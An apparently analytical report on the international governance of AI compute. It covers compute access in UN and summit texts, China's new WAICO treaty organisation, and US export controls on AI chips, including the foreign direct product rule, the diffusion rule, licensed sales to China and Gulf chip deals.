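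Dropping the word "compute" may have helped India get the American and British signatures, but there is little evidence that it did. Access to compute was not the main reason either country refused to sign in Paris, and the New Delhi text is cautious on nearly every topic. Its section on security, for example, mentions "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited an American government that opposes international regulation.

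India did gain as the host. Nolan reports a $200 billion boost in investment for India around the summit. Companies would have made many of these investments anyway, and the money was for India, not for the other countries whose access the declaration supports. The day after leaders met, India also joined the American-led supply-chain coalition Pax Silica.

### How states with little compute bargain

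The most obvious resource of states with little compute is their number. It matters most when a text needs only a majority, as the vote on the scientific panel showed. When these states seek money or chips, their number helps mainly by making refusal embarrassing. A group of them can also act on its own. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), the policy researcher Bella Wilkinson argued at a session in New Delhi that universal agreement on AI governance was out of reach, but that countries short of resources could form coalitions and perhaps pool their compute. Ten countries that can afford 200 chips each could have a useful cluster of 2,000. They would still have to agree on where to put it, whose law governs the data and who gets to use it first.

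Saurabh Garg, the chair of India's working group, proposed a platform called Maitri for sharing compute. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports that speakers at the same session warned that data centres could be underused. This is a serious problem for any access scheme, because chips lose value quickly and a country without trained engineers or steady electricity may get little from them. One speaker, Dr Gitau, therefore estimated need in hours of chip time, which a funder can check more easily than a general promise of access.

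Hosting is a second way to gain influence, but few of the poorest countries can afford it. A smaller state can gain similar influence by taking a post in the talks, as Zambia did with the Compact and El Salvador with the Geneva dialogue. Such posts cost little and let a state see every proposal early. Other states take part by invitation. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into discussions at its 2026 summit of the G7, the group of rich democracies. Brookings lists AI infrastructure among the summit's subjects. Guests can argue for access to compute, but the members control the final text.

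The third method is to frame compute as a matter of development. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* summarises an article in which two officials from India's AI programme argue that wider access would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers". A supplier can end a discussion about security by citing its own security, but if compute is a development issue, it has to explain why a hospital or university should go without. The framing also brings in development banks and aid agencies, which have budgets that a UN dialogue lacks.

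One drawback of demanding access to compute is that a supplier can satisfy the demand by selling more. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* points out that the UN's advisory body supports sharing to promote development and self-determination, while Trump administration officials want American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Both motives might lead funders to pay for the same cloud credits. The recipient would have compute only for as long as the company and its government allowed.

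*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) criticises a bargain in which developing countries offer their resources, land and access to their populations to help others expand AI. India's large market and many engineers put it in a better position than most to ask for something in return. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) discuss whether it should use such strengths as leverage instead of attempting "sovereignty moonshots", or costly projects for self-sufficiency. A small country without a comparable market has fewer choices, and the UN may be the only place where it can ask for something in return.

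### What the language is worth

Sceptics can point out that states can endorse access to compute without having to provide any. The 2024 resolutions, the Compact and the New Delhi declaration set no binding targets for compute, and there is no sign that any of them has changed a chip shipment. Broad support can itself be a bad sign. The United States and China could both sign the New Delhi declaration because it required neither of them to do anything specific.

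Supporters reply that agreed language determines what officials work on next, and the history of the fund partly supports them. A phrase about financing options led to a report, and Guterres then cited the Assembly's encouragement when asking for $3 billion. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) proposes extending this by connecting summit results to the UN's panel and dialogue. Otherwise, the work on access could lapse when the next host chooses a new theme.

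Earlier funds give some idea of the chances of success. In June 2001 the General Assembly supported a global fund against AIDS, and the next month the G8 countries promised it $1.3 billion. The resulting Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has since paid out more than $65 billion, according to the Secretary-General's report. The Digital Solidarity Fund, which Senegal's president proposed to help poor countries get online, was less successful. Governments at a UN summit in Tunis welcomed it in 2005 as an innovative and voluntary mechanism, but it raised little and closed within a few years.

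The AI fund currently looks more like the second case. It too relies on voluntary and "innovative" sources, and no group of rich governments has promised the first billion. If they did, the wording would matter much more. The tiers could determine which countries qualify, and the definition of minimum capacity could determine what they buy. Cloud services would mostly favour American companies, whereas local data centres would give Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a better chance. Washington and Beijing have so far been able to ignore these paragraphs, but they would then have a commercial reason to fight over them.

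## China's new organisation for AI cooperation

In July 2026, China founded a treaty organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). This was a different approach from the one it has taken at the United Nations, where it has had to negotiate texts with governments that could change them.

A founder has advantages that later members lack. It usually writes the first draft of the charter, and states that join after it is signed must accept or reject it as written, much like the deciding member in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Its officials tend to run the preparatory office, which often grows into the secretariat and then drafts the agendas, budgets and work plans. As host, it supplies the building and issues the visas. It also chooses which governments to approach first, so the early meetings bring together states that already agree with it on many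 issues.

China set a precedent with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in Beijing in 2015. It took about 26% of the votes. The most important decisions, such as changing the charter, need 75%, so the other members cannot make them without China. But a founder may have to make concessions to attract a wide membership. Britain, Germany and France joined the bank, and its lending rules ended up fairly close to the World Bank's.

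Other governments use the same method. Saudi Arabia hosts the Digital Cooperation Organization, a body of 16 states founded in 2020. In February 2026 its members began negotiating their own AI treaty, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait* (2026). Pakistan took over the presidency of the organisation's council at the same meeting and signed the WAICO agreement five months later.

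### From the 2023 initiative to the signing

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. The initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that disrupt the AI supply chain, but does not name the American controls. It also supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework.

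WAICO is an independent organisation outside that framework. UN Secretary-General Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China has thus kept the UN's goodwill while moving the drafting to an organisation where it has more control.

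China took the next step on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 13-point plan in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains China's clearest international proposal on compute, a call to promote "the construction of a unified computing power standard system". The phrase appears in a long sentence about clean power, networks and data centres. The plan does not specify whether the system should standardise units, billing, connections between data centres or all of these, and it sets no deadline.

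Another point of the plan assigns work on AI standards to existing bodies, naming ITU, ISO and IEC. A third calls for joint standards on the energy and water efficiency of AI, along with low-power chips. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO separately, in a speech on the same day. The plan does not mention a new organisation, so it does not make WAICO responsible for the unified compute standards it calls for.

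Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026.

Eight more countries signed two weeks later, China Central Television reported: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. These eight had no chance to amend the text. Six signed through embassy staff in Beijing, which has the same legal effect as a minister's signature but takes much less effort.

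### What the agreement provides

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO aims to promote AI cooperation and global AI governance, and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes an organisation that any state may join. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, and can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. It could therefore set up a working group on computing standards without a new treaty.

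SESEC lists three areas of work for WAICO. The first is building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges, so that developing countries get access to AI technologies and services. The second is matching supply with demand, which in practice means introducing governments that want AI systems to organisations that can provide them. Chinese companies would be the obvious suppliers among the present members. The third is supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact.

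*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), another summary, from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), puts more weight on rules. The RCC is a body of mostly former Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement at the ceremony. Its summary names harmonising technical standards as a main function of WAICO, and also lists interoperability and support for open-source software. Harmonising could mean anything from exchanging information to agreeing on common texts, and these summaries mention no obligation for members to adopt a standard.

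None of the three summaries mentions compute, chips or data centres. The closest phrase is access to "AI technologies and services", which could include time on a cloud service but doesn't commit anyone to supply it. SESEC also reports that the organisation aims for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development. Nearly the same phrase is in the American and Chinese UN resolutions of 2024, and it is now in a treaty that doesn't include the United States, still with no reference to export controls.

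The same summaries don't specify a voting rule, a formula for members' contributions or the number of ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. These provisions will determine how much control China has. *Lit review of some international organisations* finds that most UN agencies vote by majority, which is quick but leaves outvoted states open to exploitation. Unanimity makes states more willing to join and comply, but it slows decisions. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but deters weaker ones.

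Weighted votes would fit badly with China's stress on equal rights. If each member had one vote, China would need at least 19 others for a majority of the 38 members, and it would have to rely more on the Secretariat and money. If members paid in proportion to their UN dues, China would cover roughly three-quarters of the budget, because most of the others are poor or small, and that alone could give it a great deal of influence.

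The agreement has also moved more slowly than the announcements suggest. A signature usually shows only that a government intends to join, but the state is bound once it ratifies. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to ratify. Before that, no member had ratified for almost four months.

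A commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* presents those months as proof of speed and sincerity. By comparison, China's previous treaty body, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, opened less than five months after 33 states signed its convention in May 2025. Xinhua reported that on 9 November the foreign ministry was still promising to move WAICO towards operation.

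Some commentary credits the organisation with much more. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute. The institute claims that WAICO coordinates rules on classifying the risks of large models and on algorithm transparency, and has a fund for training and for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

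The institute's description of WAICO is better read as a wish list. China's foreign ministry, SESEC and the RCC do not mention the fund in their accounts of the agreement, and China would have had good reason to announce one at a ceremony with Guterres, who was seeking $3 billion for a similar purpose. The claim about rules has slightly more support, because the RCC's list includes harmonising standards, but it does not include the risk classes. The institute also makes mistakes about American policy. It dates the White House's AI action plan to July 2026, a year late, and attributes to it the control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the Biden administration had introduced in its diffusion framework.

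### What China has offered

The day after the signing, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) translates one of the plan's eight initiatives as "promoting inclusive access to AI computing power". The others concern data, open-source software, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety, and AI for the common good.

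Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) describes the compute part of the plan as "more inclusive intelligent computing services". The word "services" may mean that China intends to rent out time in its data centres rather than give away hardware. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, and its own companies want more chips than they can get, so a large gift of hardware would worsen their shortage. Rented access would be easier to provide and to withdraw. Neither of Xinhua's reports includes an amount of compute, a list of recipients or a date.

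The part on rules, which is a little more specific, proposes mechanisms to align standards and to coordinate countries' AI development strategies, governance frameworks and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows almost the same three items in a text from that organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China, Russia and India. The text also mentions voluntary support for members' AI projects through the bloc's group of banks. China seems to be placing the same language in several forums, and WAICO may have to compete with the others for money and attention.

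Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the commission's plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan doesn't name WAICO. If this reading is right, a Chinese ministry wrote the organisation's first programme before its Council had met, which would be a clear example of a founder's advantage. China could then also change or drop the programme without asking the members.

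Xi made two promises with numbers at the conference, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). China will provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries over five years, and will give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for early warnings of severe weather. The training promise comes to 1,000 places a year, or about 27 a year for each of WAICO's other 37 members if they received all of them. Both promises are useful and easy to check, but neither provides additional computing power.

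China's most valuable offer so far may be its models. Its companies publish the weights of many leading models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released during the conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 18 chips, or three standard eight-chip servers. Many governments could afford that for their own use, but serving a whole country would take far more. Free models therefore make AI cheaper to use, but developing countries still need just as many chips, most of which are American.

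### Whether rules travel with infrastructure

China may not need WAICO to pass rules if Chinese companies can spread them abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk, two researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, consider this the most consequential way for Chinese governance to spread. They fear a chain of events in which a government buys a Chinese data centre because the price is low, and Chinese consultants advise the ministry responsible. The ministry then writes rules for the next tender that suit the Chinese equipment it already has, and American or European bidders have to adapt or stay away.

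For compute, the rules would cover how a data centre reports its capacity, connects to other data centres and bills its users. The Chinese drafts on computing power networks address the same subjects. A data centre buyer faces many such choices at once. According to Fudan University, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy on technology, told the Shanghai conference that developing countries' experience with data centres should be turned into templates for others to copy, covering budgets, technology, suppliers and consultants. Whoever writes such a template could influence more purchases than a declaration would.

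Models also carry rules through their training data. A Chinese standard, TC260-003, requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that the political limits remain in a model's weights even after users remove its outer filters. But users can also retrain the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. These rules are weak evidence of who will write the rules on compute, because they concern what a model may output, and a model with published weights can run on an Nvidia chip as well as a Huawei one.

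Wong and Fedasiuk offer rather thin evidence. The $22 billion they count in Chinese digital projects since 2017 averages only about $200 million per country and includes telephone networks and surveillance cameras. For Laos and Cambodia, both WAICO members, they cite no published standard or changed law. Countries with longer records are more informative.

In April 2019 Kenya agreed with Huawei on a data centre and related "smart city" systems at Konza, a planned technology city, with about $170 million in Chinese finance. That November it passed a data protection law that closely follows the European Union's. European donors, including Germany's development agency, later supported the drafting of its national AI strategy. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, so it is on good terms with Beijing, but it did not adopt Chinese law along with the Chinese data centre. Kenyan companies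 wanted to handle data for European customers, which gave the government a stronger reason to follow the European model than the convenience of following a Chinese one.

Senegal fits the claim better. When it opened a data centre with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment in 2021, President Macky Sall ordered the government to move all state data there from servers abroad. Keeping data at home is also Chinese policy, and the data centre made it possible in Senegal. Even so, many governments without any Chinese equipment also want to keep data at home. Vietnam, which avoided Huawei in its mobile networks for years, required some companies to store data locally in a 2018 law that resembles China's. Governments seem to copy Chinese rules when these suit them politically, whether or not they have bought Chinese equipment.

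Malaysia, another WAICO member, did adopt its chip supplier's rules, but that supplier was American. Its large data centre industry depends on Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, after Washington had complained that advanced American AI chips were reaching China, Malaysia began requiring a permit for their export or transit because it feared losing its supply.

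These cases suggest that infrastructure spreads rules mainly when the buyer cannot easily replace the supplier. Buyers can choose among several suppliers of data centre buildings, servers and telephone networks, but not of the best AI chips. Huawei would gain such leverage only if a country came to depend on its chips for services it could not move to other chips, and few countries outside China have bought enough of them for that.

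### Why governments joined or stayed out

China presents WAICO as a remedy for unequal representation. The *Economic Daily* commentary argues that technology is accelerating while governance is fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little say in that governance. Ng and Chan report that Xi told the conference AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and objected to the "overstretching" of national security.

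The complaint about representation has some merit. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France initiated and the OECD now hosts, consists mostly of rich democracies, whereas WAICO is open to any state. The complaint about fragmentation is harder to reconcile with founding another organisation, especially as the UN had just set up a panel and a dialogue in which every country can take part.

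Sceptics disagree about what is wrong with the Chinese project. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be "more performative than substantive" but think it will still earn Beijing goodwill. Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, is broadly sympathetic to China's approach and believes it could help poorer countries get AI sooner. But Wu finds that the 2025 action plan's promises "lack operational substance", with no mechanism for fair technology transfer, and warns that such infrastructure could rearrange the digital divide around Chinese suppliers instead of closing it. For compute, these two worries partly offset each other, because no country will become dependent on China's offer if it remains performative.

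China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the United States launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain coalition, that December. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. This can't explain why China proposed WAICO, but it better explains the recruiting that followed, when each side had a list of members to show.

The organisation's membership list is long but uneven. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or two-fifths, including China's 1.4 billion. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI in 2024, so at most about a quarter of them have also signed a treaty. The conference in July drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals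 major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's leader attended and a Sri Lankan deputy minister spoke in favour of global governance, but neither country was among the 37. Nor were India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or any EU member.

Members have given fairly general reasons for joining. Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, warned at the conference against a system that would "marginalize developing countries". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba have a more obvious motive. They have almost no legal way to buy advanced American chips, so they lose nothing by joining a Chinese alternative and might gain a supplier.

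Most of the other members have avoided aligning themselves only with China. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Serbia would have to apply the EU AI Act, including its compute threshold, if it joined the European Union. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI to sign in Shanghai a year after opening a national supercomputer built with Nvidia's H200 chips. Membership gives Kazakhstan a seat on the Council and perhaps some training places, and for now does not require it to change the computers it buys.

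## Export controls as a source of international rules

A country that supplies something others cannot easily replace can use export controls, which are national laws, to set rules for companies worldwide. The United States does this with AI chips and the equipment for making them. China has started to do it with rare earths, a group of metals important for magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines. Foreign governments have no vote on these rules, and their companies comply mainly because they fear losing supplies.

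Trade and finance often pass through a few hubs, and a government with jurisdiction over a hub can cut others off from it, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Several of the chip industry's hubs are American. Most chip designers use software from Synopsys or Cadence, and the leading chip factories all depend on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but it could not do so for long without American software, machines and spare parts.

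### How American law reaches goods made abroad

Under the older of two main methods, a foreign-made product generally needs the same licence as an American one if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A Dutch machine worth €50 million with €6 million of such parts is at 12%, so its maker does not need an American licence under this method.

The foreign direct product rule closes much of that gap by covering goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* has two tests for advanced chips. The product test covers chips made directly from listed American technology or software, and chips from a factory that has an essential machine based on such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential. The destination test covers sales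 to listed countries, and sales anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one essential American machine, so the product test excludes very few advanced chips. Whether the controls apply therefore depends mostly on the list of destinations and buyers, which the US government can change on its own.

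In May 2020 the United States created a version of the rule for Huawei, and in August it added 38 Huawei affiliates to its blacklist and changed the rule so that it could apply to products Huawei had no part in making, according to Nagpal's *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The rule thus led a Taiwanese company to give up one of its largest customers over chips it made in Taiwan, which is about as clear a change in conduct as any rule on compute has produced.

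In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the method to AI chips and to 28 Chinese organisations already on the blacklist. It also restricted the work that American citizens and residents could do for advanced chip factories in China. Within days, the Dutch machine maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

### One sale to Malaysia

Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian data centre company orders 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips in servers that a Taiwanese company will assemble. The Taiwanese seller would go through roughly these steps:

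1. **Jurisdiction.** TSMC made the chips with American software and machines, so they meet the product test although they never enter the United States.
2. **Performance.** Each H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, the same as an H100 and well over the main limit.
3. **Destination.** A November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. A buyer with its headquarters in the United States is exempt, but the seller must report the sale.
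4. **Ownership.** If the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, the sale needs a licence in any country, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.
5. **Use.** If the buyer plans to rent 40% of its chips to a Chinese company, that is 800 chips and about 12.7 million TPP. This exceeds the new limit of 12 million for data centres and so requires a licence too.
6. **Review.** The Commerce Department considers the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. They can attach conditions, such as limits on the buyer's customers.
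7. **Resale.** If the Malaysian company later sells the servers to a neighbour or ships them to Thailand, it may need permission again.

American law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller cannot avoid asking who the customers are. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advises exporters to trace a buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to sellers' compliance departments. A Malaysian company with no American assets fears a ban on future purchases, even though it might not fear an American fine.

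### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies decided on many export controls together through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: almost all of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept common lists of goods, including computers, that they would not freely sell to communist countries. Any member that wanted to make an exception, including the United States, had to ask the others, and a single objection could stop the sale.

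CoCom had no treaty and no penalties of its own. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from a Norwegian company. After the sale came to light in 1987, the US Congress backed up CoCom's consensus by barring Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

The United States has not always been able to make foreign companies follow its rules. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour their contracts anyway, and the administration lifted the sanctions that November. Its legal claim was similar to today's, but European governments wanted the gas and were prepared to protect their companies.

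CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with Russia as a member and now has 42 participating states, not including China. Each member applies the arrangement's lists of sensitive goods under its own law, and none can veto another's sale. But members agree on the lists by consensus, so one government can keep an item off them. Russia has blocked most significant additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has little reason to approve controls that other members would apply to Russia itself and to China, its most important supplier.

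Other members have responded with matching national controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and some chip technologies, with a licence exemption for countries that adopted equivalent controls. A year later the European Commission added to the EU's common list several items that Wassenaar members had failed to agree on, including some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, but companies now have to compare several national lists that may differ in their details and dates.

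### How Japan and the Netherlands came to match American rules

The October 2022 controls stopped American companies from selling many advanced chipmaking machines to China. Those companies feared losing Chinese customers to the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. China would then have got the machines despite the controls. The Biden administration had acted before its allies agreed to similar controls, so it needed them to adopt their own.

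Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and American officials had already lobbied the Dutch government about them. The Netherlands licensed a sale to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2018, but let the licence lapse the next year before any machine was delivered. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached a wider understanding in Washington, which they never published. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with licences for the more advanced of its deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Neither country's rules mention China. The United States chose the subject of the talks, but Japan and the Netherlands each decided which equipment to control.

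In October 2023 Washington took a more coercive step. For certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories, it lowered the share of American content that triggers US export controls from 25% to zero. A single American part would now bring such a machine under US controls, unless the exporting country controlled the machine itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought two more ASML models under its own licensing. Dutch officials could then decide on those sales, but the Dutch controls now covered the range of machines Washington wanted.

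That December the Bureau of Industry and Security created foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. It exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls it considered adequate. An allied government could therefore write its own rule or leave its companies under the American one. This limited choice makes later Dutch and Japanese rules poor evidence that those governments would have acted alone.

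### The tiered rule and its withdrawal

Until 2025, most American AI chip controls applied to rivals and to countries that might pass chips on to them. The diffusion framework, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued on 13 January of that year, covered the whole world and divided countries into three tiers. The first tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were in the third tier and could expect to be refused.

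All other countries were in the second tier, including 17 of the 27 EU members. A company there could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Larger purchases counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data centre companies that passed a security review could buy chips outside the cap. An American cloud company that passed had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

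These percentages would have determined how compute is distributed worldwide more directly than anything the United Nations has discussed, but they never took effect. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and insulted friendly countries by treating them as second-tier.

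On the same day, the agency warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, with penalties including prison. It reasoned that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without a licence. The warning applied even to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, which is unusually far for a licence rule to reach. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it, so a company operating in both countries could have broken one country's law by obeying the other's.

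Withdrawing the framework took much longer than announcing it. According to Wise and colleagues, exporters were unsure whether the withdrawal had also ended an older rule requiring licences for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. Officials said in May 2026 that the older rule still applied. Fudan University discusses a leaked draft replacement that would have tiered licences by purchase size, with relatively easy licensing for purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. 3DTested reports that the Commerce Department denied it was returning to the old system, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

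The November 2026 rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, stresses that American cloud companies gained an exemption in the five newly restricted countries. The repeal removed the worldwide tiers, but the rules have favored American operators under both administrations.

### Licensed sales to China

The US government has also used export licences to set conditions on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it decided to allow them again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. On 8 December President Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the more powerful H200 in return for 25%, as *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts.

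The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration found another way to collect money on chips sold to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must pass through the United States for testing before they can go to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this testing requirement to a 25% tariff that applies when the chips enter the United States.

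The Bureau of Industry and Security lists several further conditions in the January 2026 rule. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau combined. The Chinese buyer must screen its own cloud customers, and the exporter must give the U.S. government a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

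An American rule thus prescribes how a Chinese data centre should treat its customers. American officials can check the laboratory results much more easily than the customer screening, because inspections in China need Beijing's cooperation. Oddly, the rule has officials consider an H200 sale to a company in Shanghai case by case, while they still presume they will refuse a sale to the same company's subsidiary in Singapore.

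A supplier country gains little influence from licensing chip exports if the other government tells its companies not to buy the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying it. In January, Mayer Brown (2026) described China's receptivity to American chips as uncertain.

### Gulf deals and the export programme

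Since late 2023, exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have required US licences, because American officials feared that the chips would end up in China. Both countries have money and energy and strongly want AI data centres, so Washington could use access to the chips in negotiations.

At least one large company changed its business in response to American demands before any big delivery of chips. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The May 2025 agreements were much larger in scale. The planned supply under the Emirati agreement is 500,000 chips a year, about ten times what the tiered rule's national cap would have allowed over three years. The Saudi agreement includes more than $80 billion in cross-border investments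 between companies, Egan reports.

Deliveries have been slower than announced. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security and reporting requirements. For G42 that was 7% of the annual figure. By approving chips in batches, the department can keep asking for further concessions, such as Gulf investment in American data centres. The Gulf governments lose some of their freedom to deal with China, but they get far more chips than most countries and will have computing power that others want to rent.

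The Trump administration wants to turn such deals into a general programme. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers, each including chips, servers, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but exporters still need any licences that apply. A buyer that takes a whole package would also adopt American technical specifications and find it harder to replace one layer with a Chinese product. Few governments outside the Gulf can afford such packages without help, so the American loans may matter as much as the technology.

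### Remote access, location checks and the defence bill

For years Chinese companies could legally rent the best chips abroad, though they could not import them. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a Californian company that was not blacklisted, although its parent, the server maker Inspur, was. Between April 2024 and February 2026 Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion in technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. The eventual users included ByteDance and Alibaba.

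The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access. The administration then issued its November rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule still regulates chip sales, but whether a sale is allowed now depends on who will use the data centre. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes much closer scrutiny of independent data centre companies. Morrison Foerster gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day wait.

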